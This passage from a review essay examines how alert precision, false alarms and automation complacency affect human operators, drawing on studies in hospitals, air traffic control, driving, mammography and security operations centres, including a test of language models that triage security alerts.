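An older hospital study found much higher precision for a different kind of alert. In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012) used the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients treated at a large hospital near Pittsburgh between 2002 and 2006. Their software learned which drugs and laboratory tests doctors usually ordered for patients in a given condition. It raised an alert when a decision was improbable by that standard and still looked improbable at the next daily update. Experts in critical care reviewed 222 of the alerts and judged between 25 and 66 percent of them to be true, depending on the type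 of decision and how unusual it was. The percentage was highest for the most unusual decisions, as one would expect from a stricter threshold. The result is weak evidence about bedside monitors, because the experts were judging old records and the alerts were about possible mistakes in treatment. Hauskrecht and colleagues also note that hospitals commonly switch off alert rules that produce too many false alerts, and that clinicians may ignore the rules that remain.

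Air traffic control has more direct measurements. Its conflict alerts warn a controller that two aircraft are on course to pass too close. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of these alerts were a nuisance at centres that handle aircraft between airports. For warnings that an aircraft was too low, the figure was 91 percent. They based the estimates on how long alerts lasted and how often and when controllers responded. This method may count a true alert as a nuisance if the controller wrongly ignored it.

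*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports a far worse case, in which a system covering upper airspace in West Africa produced 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months and experts judged 313 of them false. The study traced the false alerts partly to technical causes, so the rarity of real conflicts may not be the only explanation. Engineers can presumably fix these causes without changing the alert threshold.

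These percentages also depend on what counts as false. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, separate two kinds of mistaken collision warning. They call a warning a false alarm if it sounds at random and makes no sense to the driver, and unnecessary if it sounds in a situation that the algorithm treats as hazardous but the driver does not, such as when the car ahead brakes and then turns off the road. The two kinds lower precision equally, but drivers may react to them quite differently.

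### The cry-wolf effect

People who have answered many false alerts tend to answer the next one more slowly, or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and usually cite *Cry Wolf*, Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. The usual explanation is that each false alert reduces the operator's trust in the system.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how the effect grows as precision falls. They gave 138 students a demanding task that required thought and hand control, and interrupted it with alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the precision of the alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter of them. The other 10 percent or so answered all of the alarms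 or none.

Matching the response rate to the alerts' precision is a poor strategy for an operator who cannot tell true alerts from false ones. Suppose precision is 75 percent and both errors are equally bad. An operator who answers every alert makes the right decision 75 percent of the time. An operator who answers a random three-quarters of them is right in only 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 of cases, or 62.5 percent. When a miss is worse than a wasted response, answering every alert can make sense even at low precision. At the 15 percent precision of the invented system, the operator should do so as long as a miss is more than 5.5 times as bad as a wasted response.

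Matching makes more sense if the operator can use the evidence to pick out the true alerts, as the nurse and the screener can to some extent. Manzey and colleagues tested how much difference checking the evidence makes in four experiments with 256 participants, who did a simulated quality-control task with an alert system alongside other tasks. The alerts' precision ranged from 10 to 90 percent.

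In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alert was true, and most of them left a substantial number of alerts unanswered when precision was 50 percent or lower. In the second, participants could check the underlying data, though this took time away from another task, and the cry-wolf effect was much smaller. It stayed small in the third experiment, where checking took more effort. The fourth experiment added another task, and the heavier workload changed how people responded.

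Manzey and colleagues lowered the precision of alerts by making faulty products rarer, so participants with less precise alerts also had fewer faults to find. They may therefore have left some alerts unanswered because faults were rare, not because they distrusted the system. This limitation is hard to avoid, and in a hospital or an airport, rare problems and imprecise alerts nearly always occur together.

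When people cannot check individual alerts, they are more likely to respond to all of them or none, instead of matching their response rate to the share of alerts that are true. Manzey and colleagues cite Bliss's review of his own studies, in which at most 12 percent of participants used this all-or-none strategy when they could check the alerts. When they could not, the figure reached 52 percent in some studies.

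### Are compliance and reliance independent?

The cry-wolf effect is a loss of compliance, the tendency to act on an alert. In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance, the tendency to assume all is well when there is no alert, and proposed that the two have different causes. Compliance should depend on precision, the probability that an alert is true. Reliance should depend on the negative predictive value, the probability that nothing is wrong when there is no alert. If so, false alerts would reduce only compliance, and system misses would reduce only reliance.

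Wiczorek and Meyer measure both behaviours as shifts in the operator's criterion:

- compliance = criterion without the system − criterion when the system alerts
- reliance = criterion when the system is silent − criterion without the system

A compliant operator needs less evidence than usual to report an event after an alert, and a reliant operator needs more when the system is silent. In the invented watch, the operator's criterion is 0.90 without alerts. With alerts, the operator finds 81 of the 90 flagged events. If all 53 of the operator's false reports began as false alerts, the criterion after an alert is about −0.02, and compliance, which is the drop in the criterion, is about 0.92. Reliance appears as the operator's lower recall on events the system misses.

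Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested Meyer's proposal with pilots who flew a simulated drone along a route, searched for targets on the ground and watched four gauges for system failures. An automated aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure. When the aid missed more failures, only reliance fell, as Meyer would predict. When it gave more false alerts, both reliance and compliance seemed to fall, but each pilot met only a few errors and the statistical evidence was weak. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues repeated part of the study while tracking the pilots' eyes. Frequent false alerts drew the pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from their other work. Meyer would expect this after misses, but not after false alerts.

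Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, then designed an experiment with many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key when the gauge's value left a permitted range. To check, they had to read the value and work out its difference from a target number. Each student did 80 scored 30-second trials, and the value left the range in half of them.

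One group had no aid, and the other three had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. The researchers told the students whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it would make.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alert-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alerts | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| System misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
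| Precision of the aid | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Recall of the aid | – | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| d′ of the students | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Both imperfect aids were correct in 60 percent of trials, but the aid prone to false alerts did more harm. Students who used it were significantly worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid. The difference between students who used the miss-prone aid and the unaided group could easily be due to chance.

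Compliance changed as Meyer predicted. Students with the false-alert-prone aid still reported 93 percent of the failures it flagged, but took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. The checking often failed, since they accepted 35 percent of the false alerts. Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid reported every failure it flagged, as quickly as those with the perfect aid.

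Students did not rely on the aid as predicted. The false-alert-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until an alert and concentrated on the joystick. Dixon and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the students tracked the target before any alert or failure had occurred. The average tracking error was 243 with the false-alert-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, compared with about 100 and 130 in the other two groups. False alerts had therefore made students keep checking the gauge, even though the absence of an alert reliably meant that there was no failure. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, so false alerts disturbed tracking at least as much as misses did, but not clearly more.

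Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. A false alert is easy to notice and often annoying, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until the end of the trial. People might therefore come to regard the whole system as error-prone, without distinguishing false alerts from misses. The frequent voice alerts may also have distracted the students. Or the students may have looked at the gauge in advance, to be ready to judge the next alert. The researchers doubt this last explanation because the students then took longer to decide, but the aid spoke in 72 of the 80 trials, which gave the students good reason to prepare. If they were preparing, they may have trusted the aid when it was silent and looked at the gauge only because they expected an alert soon.

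Later research has not settled the matter. Manzey and colleagues list four studies in which false alerts mainly affected how operators responded to alerts and misses mainly affected how much they trusted the system's silence, and three in which false alerts affected both. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, report that precision strongly affects reliance only when it is below about 75 percent. The two behaviours are different, since misses in Dixon's experiment changed only one of them, but they are not fully independent, because frequent false alerts can also reduce the operator's trust in the system's silence.

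A low threshold should free the operator from watching, because the system will miss very little, but the students in Dixon's experiment did not get this benefit, and their work on both tasks suffered. However, the experiment can't show that designers should prefer misses in general, because failures occurred in half of the trials. Students with the miss-prone aid therefore knew they had to keep watching, and they accepted its silence in only 5 percent of the trials where it missed a failure. An operator who meets one event in a thousand silent intervals has far less reason to look.

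### Controllers who did not cry wolf

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), the best field test of the cry-wolf effect, found no sign of it. The study examined aircraft tracks and controllers' actions around 495 conflict alerts, of which 45 percent were false, with a range from 28 to 58 percent. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), an earlier report on the same research, gives the number of centres as five.

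Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. This was not clearly a cry-wolf effect, because there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at these centres responded later. They seem to have ignored alerts that needed no response. Often they had changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they had seen the conflict developing on their screens. Wickens and colleagues concluded that these unanswered alerts were not a reason to change the alert algorithms substantially.

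This is observational evidence from a handful of centres, which may differ in traffic and training as well as in false alerts. It also fits the laboratory results better than it first appears to, because 42 percent of the alerts were true even at the highest false-alert rate. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when precision was 39 percent or more, and clearly slowed down only at 25 percent. The controllers could also check every alert against the radar display, and Manzey and colleagues found that the effect shrank when people could check alerts this way. When a conflict was hard to visualise, the controllers relied more on the alert system and complied with it less. The study therefore gives little reassurance about systems with a precision of 10 percent or less, or about operators who cannot easily see what the alert is about.

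### Drivers who ignored good warnings

Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found that drivers made no use of warnings from either a good system or a useless one. If people adjusted their behaviour to the precision of alerts, the drivers should have made more use of the good system.

In the first experiment, 46 licensed drivers watched dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds and reported whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Every clip contained a hazard. In the conditions with warnings, three short beeps sounded in 80 percent of the clips, between half a second before the hazard appeared and a tenth of a second after. Drivers responded faster with the beeps, by about 0.4 seconds when the beeps came earliest. They used the warnings even though some hazards came without one.

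The second experiment added false alerts. Another 48 drivers watched clips, only half of which contained a hazard. For one group, the warning system was right in 80 percent of clips, so 80 of its 100 warnings were true and it missed 20 hazards. For the other group, it was right in 50 percent, so a warning gave no information about whether a clip contained a hazard. Neither system made drivers faster or more accurate at detecting hazards than they were in a block of clips without warnings. A Bayesian analysis favoured the conclusion that the warnings had no effect over the possibility that the experiment had failed to detect one.

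It was sensible for drivers to ignore the system that was no better than a coin toss. They also ignored a system with a precision of 80 percent. A simpler explanation than an extreme cry-wolf effect is that the drivers already identified about 93 percent of hazards correctly, so its alerts added little. Song and Wolfe acknowledge that this high accuracy may have hidden a benefit, and that warnings might help distracted or tired drivers. The beeps still had some effect, since in clips without a hazard the drivers answered sooner after a false alert than when there was no alert.

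The two experiments differ in more than false alerts, so comparing them can't show how much of the change the false alerts caused. Hazards appeared in every clip of the first experiment and in half the clips of the second, so drivers in the first could treat any beep as a signal to respond. In both experiments, hazards were far more common than on real roads. The beeps were also simpler than the warnings in real cars, which may use lights and vibration and indicate how urgent the danger is.

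Song and Wolfe suggest that the number of false alerts may matter, as well as their proportion. Drivers met eight or fewer false alerts per session in earlier simulator studies, where warnings helped despite some false alerts, but at least 20 in the second experiment. The simulated roads may also have made it easier for drivers to see a mistaken warning as merely unnecessary, which harms compliance less. Nobody has yet directly tested whether there is a critical number, but if there is, a busy system could suffer the cry-wolf effect even with high precision. An intensive-care bed with 350 alarms a day, half of them false, would produce 20 false alerts in under three hours.

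## What happens to the events the system misses?

People who work with alerts often find fewer of the events the system misses than they would without alerts. The clearest evidence among professionals comes from a 2004 study of mammogram readers, and laboratory experiments have since found the same pattern. Part of this loss is a reasonable response to a useful system, but it can cancel out the benefit of the alerts for other events. When a system closes cases before anyone looks at them, nobody finds the events it missed in those cases.

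### Cancers that the software did not mark

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 readers who could see the CAD software's output with 19 who could not. Both groups read the same 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which contained cancer. The researchers chose cases so that the software's output was wrong for half of the cancers.

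The readers with the software found a significantly smaller share of the cancers than the readers without it, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The researchers did not assign readers to the groups at random. They tested the group without software later, to make sense of unexpected results from the group with it. The readers without software may have been better readers, but that should give them an advantage on every kind of cancer, and their advantage was largest where the software had failed.

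When software misses half of the cancers, the loss on those cases could easily outweigh any gain on the rest, but a high miss rate does not always lower the total number found. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software missed 15 of 31 cancers, yet 17 of the 19 radiologists found more cancers with its marks than without. One possible reason is that the software also marked most of the image sets without cancer, so the radiologists had few chances to treat the absence of a mark as an all-clear.

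Experience gives only partial protection against a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion after showing them a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The least experienced chose the correct category for about 80 percent of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 percent. Because every reading came with a suggestion, and a wrong category can be too high as well as too low, the experiment measures how far a suggestion can sway radiologists but not how many cancers they would have found alone.

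Clinical data make it hard to measure how many cancers radiologists miss because the software did not mark them. The cancers that software overlooks may be faint or unusual, and radiologists would miss many of them anyway. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing at random which cancers to mark.

### Laboratory searches for rare cancers

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) trained volunteers to find tumours that the researchers had inserted into real mammograms. The volunteers missed fewer tumours when a computer cue marked them, but more when the cue failed to mark them. In some of the experiments, the volunteers looked for a range of cancerous and benign growths, and they were more likely to misidentify a growth that lay outside the cue.

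Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether the timing of the cue matters. For each type of display, participants with no training in reading mammograms judged 1,000 images, 100 of which contained a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of these cancer images, was in the wrong place in 20, and was absent from the other 20. A box also appeared in a quarter of the healthy images.

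| Display | When the box appeared | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Together with the image | 26% in one experiment, 29% in the other |
| Interactive | After a first answer, if the participant asked for it | 32% |
| Confirm | After a first answer, every time | 21% |

The confirm display gave the fewest misses. Its comparison with the automatic display is more reliable than its comparison with the interactive display, because the same people used both the confirm and automatic displays. The miss rates of 21 percent for the confirm display and 32 percent for the interactive display come from separate experiments, and Kunar encouraged participants to take their time only in the experiment with the confirm display. Participants using the interactive display also asked for the box in only 34 percent of images, so they did most of their searches without it.

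These percentages cover all the cancers, including those the box marked correctly. In the experiment that compared the automatic and confirm displays, participants using the automatic display missed only 6 percent of the cancers inside a box. Since they missed 29 percent overall, they must have missed roughly 40 percent or more of the others. With the confirm display, which delayed the cue, participants missed 11 percent of the cancers inside a box, but they did much better than with the automatic display when the box was in the wrong place. When there was no box, the difference between the displays could easily be due to chance.

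Even the gain with misplaced boxes may be smaller than it looks. Participants reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. They took about 1.3 seconds over their first answer and only half a second over their second, so they can hardly have searched the image again. Kunar thinks they probably trusted that the box had caught something they had overlooked. If so, some of them gave the right answer for the wrong reason, and a doctor acting on that answer would have examined healthy tissue. However, the confirm display did not increase false reports of cancer on healthy images with a box, which would be surprising if participants generally tended to believe the box.

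The 2022 experiments had no group without cues, so they cannot show whether recall on system misses fell below the unassisted level. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* (Kunar, Montana and Watson, 2024) included such a group. More than 600 online volunteers each searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. Depending on their group, volunteers saw boxes that correctly marked 4, 8 or 10 of the cancers, or saw no boxes.

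Participants missed fewer cancers when the boxes were more accurate, but no group missed significantly more or fewer than the volunteers without boxes. When the boxes marked 8 of the 12 cancers, the two totals were almost the same. If correct boxes helped people, as they did in the 2017 experiments, an unchanged total means that people found fewer of the other four cancers than they would have found without boxes. The benefit and harm seem to have roughly balanced at that level of accuracy, but this estimate is rough because each person saw only 12 cancers, and it comes from people without medical training.

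The researchers also told some groups how often the box would mark the cancer. This did not reduce misses, and it led to more false reports when the boxes marked 4 or 8 of the cancers.

### How a cue leads people to miss an event

A cue can cause a miss by drawing the eye to the wrong place. A red box stands out from the grey tissue around it, and people may find it hard to look elsewhere first. This fits Kunar's finding that a misplaced box did less harm when it appeared after an initial search.

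People may also stop looking too soon, which causes most misses of rare targets even without a cue, according to eye-tracking research that Kunar and colleagues review. Expecting a cue may make this worse. Kunar describes an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who expected computer marks later looked at less of the image beforehand than people who expected none, seemingly because they relied on the software to catch what they missed. But Kunar's own participants missed fewer cancers with the confirm display than with the automatic one, which counts against this as a general objection to delayed cues.

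Finally, people may take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. In both of Kunar's 2022 experiments, participants' criterion was highest for images without a box, meaning they needed the most evidence before reporting a cancer in those images. The next section covers theories of attention and trust proposed to explain this reliance.

Observers can be right to set a higher criterion when the system gives no alert. In Kunar's 2022 experiments, 10 percent of all images contained a cancer, but the rate was 26 percent (80 of 305) among images with a box and 3 percent (20 of 695) among those without one. An observer who knows these rates should require more evidence before reporting a cancer in an image without a box.

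Signal detection theory shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an ideal observer has a d′ of 2, treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and uses a box only as a sign that the image may contain a cancer. The observer's best criterion is then ln(900 / 100) / 2, or 1.10, without boxes. With boxes, it falls to ln(225 / 80) / 2, or 0.52, for images that have one and rises to ln(675 / 20) / 2, or 1.76, for images that don't.

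| | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on the 80 cancers in images with a box | 46% | 69% |
| Recall on the 20 cancers in images without a box | 46% | 22% |
| Recall on all 100 cancers | 46% | 59% |
| False reports in 900 healthy images | 16 | 16 |

This observer examines every image equally well and never loses concentration, yet recall on cancers without a box falls by half. The observer still finds 13 more cancers in total, with about the same number of false reports. Low recall on events the system misses therefore does not prove automation complacency. Stronger evidence of a problem is a fall in the total number of events found, as in the study by Alberdi and colleagues, or a loss of the ability to tell events from non-events.

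The calculation also assumes that the observer knows how often the system misses events and that a miss is no worse than a false report. An observer who overestimates the system will set the criterion too high when there is no alert. If a missed cancer is far worse than a needless call-back, the criterion should be lower for all images, including those the system has not marked with a box.

### Nurses who saw misleading predictions

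Some systems give every patient a risk score, so a missed emergency can appear as a low score. A nurse may find this more reassuring than no alert. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment on such scores. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. The researchers counted higher concern for patients who had an emergency, and lower concern for those who did not, as better performance.

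All participants could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases they also saw an AI prediction of the patient's percentage chance of needing emergency care, in others AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and in others both. The researchers compared all three with cases that participants judged without AI.

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) report that participants performed 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone affected performance in a similar way, but less strongly.

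These percentages refer to ratings of concern, not recall, which cannot fall by more than 100 percent. The effect on patients depends on how concerned a nurse must be before acting. If a misleading prediction lowers a nurse's concern for a deteriorating patient from 9 to 6, the nurse may still go to the bedside, but a drop from 6 to 3 might keep the nurse away. Morey and colleagues report that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, when misleading predictions accompanied routine cases. Some loss of recall therefore seems likely, but we cannot tell how much from the ratings.

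The algorithm performed poorly on cases that participants found easy without it. In principle, each could have made up for the other's weaknesses. But participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and they lost their advantage on those cases. The researchers do not think participants were being lazy or had knowingly left the decision to the AI.

The figures of 96 to 120 percent are for the worst predictions, which the researchers included on purpose. They are not estimates of the average effect in a hospital, where the harm would depend on how often such predictions occur. Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how well experienced staff would cope.

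### Cases that nobody sees

A radiologist can still find a cancer that the software missed, and a nurse can still read the vital signs. But if a system closes cases or removes them from view, the operator's recall on those cases is zero. Joint recall is then the share of events the system passes on, multiplied by the operator's recall on those events.

Hiding every interval without an alert can be worthwhile. In the invented watch, the operator would find 81 events instead of 84 and would have 9,415 fewer intervals to watch. But if the system flagged only 60 of the 100 events, the operator would find 54 with the same 90 percent recall on flagged events, compared with 70 without any system.

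Security operations centres, where analysts watch computer networks for attacks, have a strong reason to accept this trade-off because they receive far more alerts than they can investigate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do the first check. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity and sampled 1,247 of the alerts it produced, 225 of which came from an attack. A language model searched the records surrounding each alert, then closed the alert or passed it to an analyst.

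The researchers tried five common ways of organising this work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Even the best method closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, or 40.4 percent, and the worst closed 70.2 percent. An analyst would have had little reason to suspect the best method, because its scores imply that 134 of the 135 alerts it passed on were real attacks. But about one in twelve of the 1,112 alerts it closed also belonged to the attack.

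Many of the wrong decisions followed searches that found nothing. With one method, in which the result of each search guided the next, the model closed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when every search came back empty and 30.3 percent when at least one search returned a record. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, so closing an alert on that basis is like a screener clearing a bag because the software drew no box. Across the five methods, though, only 211 of the 602 wrongly closed alerts followed investigations that found no records. In the other two-thirds or so, the model had found some records and still closed the alert.

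Asking the model to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system with three parts. The first gathers evidence and proposes a decision, the second challenges the proposal, and the third decides, applying a stricter standard of evidence for closing an alert. This system closed only seven of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1 percent, and passed 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the first part alone caught as many attacks as the whole system. The other two parts may mainly have reduced the number of harmless alerts passed on, although this reduction could be due to chance.

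The test was easier than these results suggest. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that forwarded only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, while the redesigned system caught 218. The redesigned system also missed four of the five alerts from less common stages of the attack. However, in a second recording with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. Both tests used replayed data, and no human analysts took part.

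Analysts who see only what a system passes on also struggle to notice when the system stops working. Suppose a fault makes the system in the invented watch miss half the events it used to flag. It would raise 45 fewer true alerts, but the 495 false ones would continue. If the watch lasted ten shifts, the average would fall from about 58 alerts per shift to 54, which is well within normal variation.

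*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which checks up to five million data points a day for disease outbreaks and reporting errors. When the group tried statistical alerts, it received tens of thousands a day. When reviewers found nothing interesting among them, they could not tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were badly set. They gave up on the alerts and browsed the data by hand, guided partly by the news, but they missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

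The group replaced the alerts with a ranking. Software now scores each data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect, and reviewers work down the list until they judge it no longer worth continuing. They recorded up to 49 events per session, up from one or two when they browsed by hand. Joshi and colleagues did not measure how many events the reviewers missed further down the list, so the effect on recall is unknown.

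## Why do people stop checking an alert system?

People tend to check an automated system less once it has worked well for a while, especially when other tasks compete for their attention. Experiments since 1993 support this. Researchers still disagree about when checking less is a mistake and when it is a sensible use of limited time, and about how far results from novices in a laboratory apply to experienced operators.

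### The irony of leaving people to monitor

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem ten years before experimenters measured it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants where automatic control did the routine work and operators watched for faults. Citing Mackworth, she argued that nobody can watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it, so an automatic alarm is needed. But then the operator has to notice when the alarm itself stops working, and operators will not monitor automation effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time.

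The obvious remedies don't reliably keep operators attentive. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers can display the correct values next to the actual ones, but operators will not watch that display either if the computer rarely fails. Bainbridge also thought that making the computer fail more often on purpose would be a mistake because operators would stop trusting it, though later researchers have tried training people with deliberate failures.

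Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer processes more information, and faster, than a person can, the operator cannot follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

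Both Mackworth's own results and the English mammography study suggest that Bainbridge's half-hour limit is too strict. The irony of asking people to check a system that outperforms them also applies less to many alert systems than to automatic control. A nurse can check a monitor's alert by examining the patient, without following the monitor's calculations. But Bainbridge's prediction that operators would stop monitoring a system with a good record was specific enough to test.

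### Experiments with a simulated cockpit

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied 40 people who flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants manually kept a drifting marker on target and managed the fuel, while an automated routine watched for malfunctions. When the routine missed one, the participant had to notice it and step in.

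The researchers defined the routine's reliability as its recall, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the malfunctions that the routine missed than participants with changing reliability.

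When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that participants also detected more than 70 percent of malfunctions when they monitored by hand. Their detection rate fell substantially when the routine took over and they had the other two tasks to do.

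People seem to settle into a habit of leaving an automated routine alone when its performance stays the same. A shortage of failures is unlikely to explain the difference between constant and changing reliability, because a routine that spends half its time at high reliability and half at low misses about as many malfunctions as the average of one that is always good and one that is always poor. The level of reliability matters too. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

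The participants in the 1993 study were not pilots. The automated routine also failed repeatedly, whereas a good alert system may go for weeks without a miss, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) let the automation fail only once in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. One group did all three flight tasks, a second only monitored the engine, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

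People who did all three tasks were worse at noticing the single failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last ten. The group with the simple vigilance task showed the same decline. Only the people who did nothing but monitor the engine performed equally well early and late.

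The participants doing the simple task had no other work, so competing work cannot explain their decline. Molloy and Parasuraman may have found two separate causes of poor monitoring. Other tasks can distract people from an automated system, and a dull display can lose their attention even when they have nothing else to do. The engine display was perhaps complex enough to keep people interested for half an hour. A night-shift nurse or a security guard may face both causes in the same shift.

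### An explanation based on attention

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both depend on how people divide their attention. Researchers had usually treated the two as separate problems.

In one model, an operator's tendency to become complacent depends on the system's track record and the operator's attitude to technology. This tendency has little effect until the operator has a reason to look elsewhere, such as a heavy workload. The operator then pays more attention to manual tasks and checks the underlying data less often, or looks at it without taking much in.

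When the system is right, an operator who doesn't check it saves effort without harm and becomes a little more likely to skip the check next time. When the system is wrong, the operator may miss an event that triggered no alert (an omission error) or act on a false alert (a commission error). An operator who notices the failure trusts the system less and starts checking it again.

With a good system, nearly all of this experience encourages operators to check less. An operator who stopped checking the silent intervals in the invented watch would miss nothing for hundreds of intervals in a row, and might never learn of the first event they did miss.

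Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, possibly because practice with a system that rarely fails gives people more of the experience that led them to check less. They found complacency among both experts and novices. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

Experts are affected too, but sometimes less than people with less experience. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled the most experienced radiologists less often than the least experienced. The review's conclusion about training is stronger than its evidence allows, because a review can only show that the kinds of training people have tried did not work.

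### What operators look at and think about

Eye-tracking studies support the idea that attention moves away from an automated task. In studies reviewed by Gouraud and colleagues in 2017, operators looked at the raw information less often when automation was running than when they did the work by hand. According to Merritt and colleagues, operators who missed automation failures also looked less at the relevant part of the screen than those who caught them.

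In two experiments that Merritt and colleagues describe, people still failed to monitor the automated task well when it was moved to the centre of the screen. This fits the claim that operators can look at something without taking it in, and suggests that a more prominent display will not restore proper checking by itself.

People do not always use the attention that automation frees for other work. The 2017 review describes a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots thought more about unrelated matters at higher levels of automation, when they were not interacting with the system, although they could have used the time to plan the rest of the flight. The review suggests that complacency may lead to mind wandering, but that mind wandering may also come first and make people complacent.

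*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018) tested whether a more reliable system causes more mind wandering. Sixteen employees of ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles for about 50 minutes on each of two days. They had to acknowledge its manoeuvres and order an emergency descent if the drone was heading for a collision. The autopilot chose the wrong side for 27 of 67 groups of obstacles on one day and for only five on the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a question on a second screen about what they had been thinking.

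Participants reported thoughts unrelated to the task in 30 percent of their answers in the first ten minutes and 47 percent in the last ten. They trusted the unreliable autopilot less and found it more demanding to supervise, but their minds wandered about as often as with the reliable one. When their minds wandered, they rated the task as less demanding and their pupils were smaller, which the researchers took as signs of lower engagement.

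The experiment had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect of reliability. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people's minds wander mainly because they trust the system. Operators who distrust a system may also stop paying attention to it if the watch is long enough, and complacency would not explain what they then miss.

Some people may also be more prone to complacency than others. Researchers have mostly measured this with a questionnaire from 1993. One question is whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a bank teller. Merritt and colleagues object that the questionnaire mainly measures trust in particular machines. Some of its questions mention video recorders and library card catalogues, and its structure is based on answers from only 139 people.

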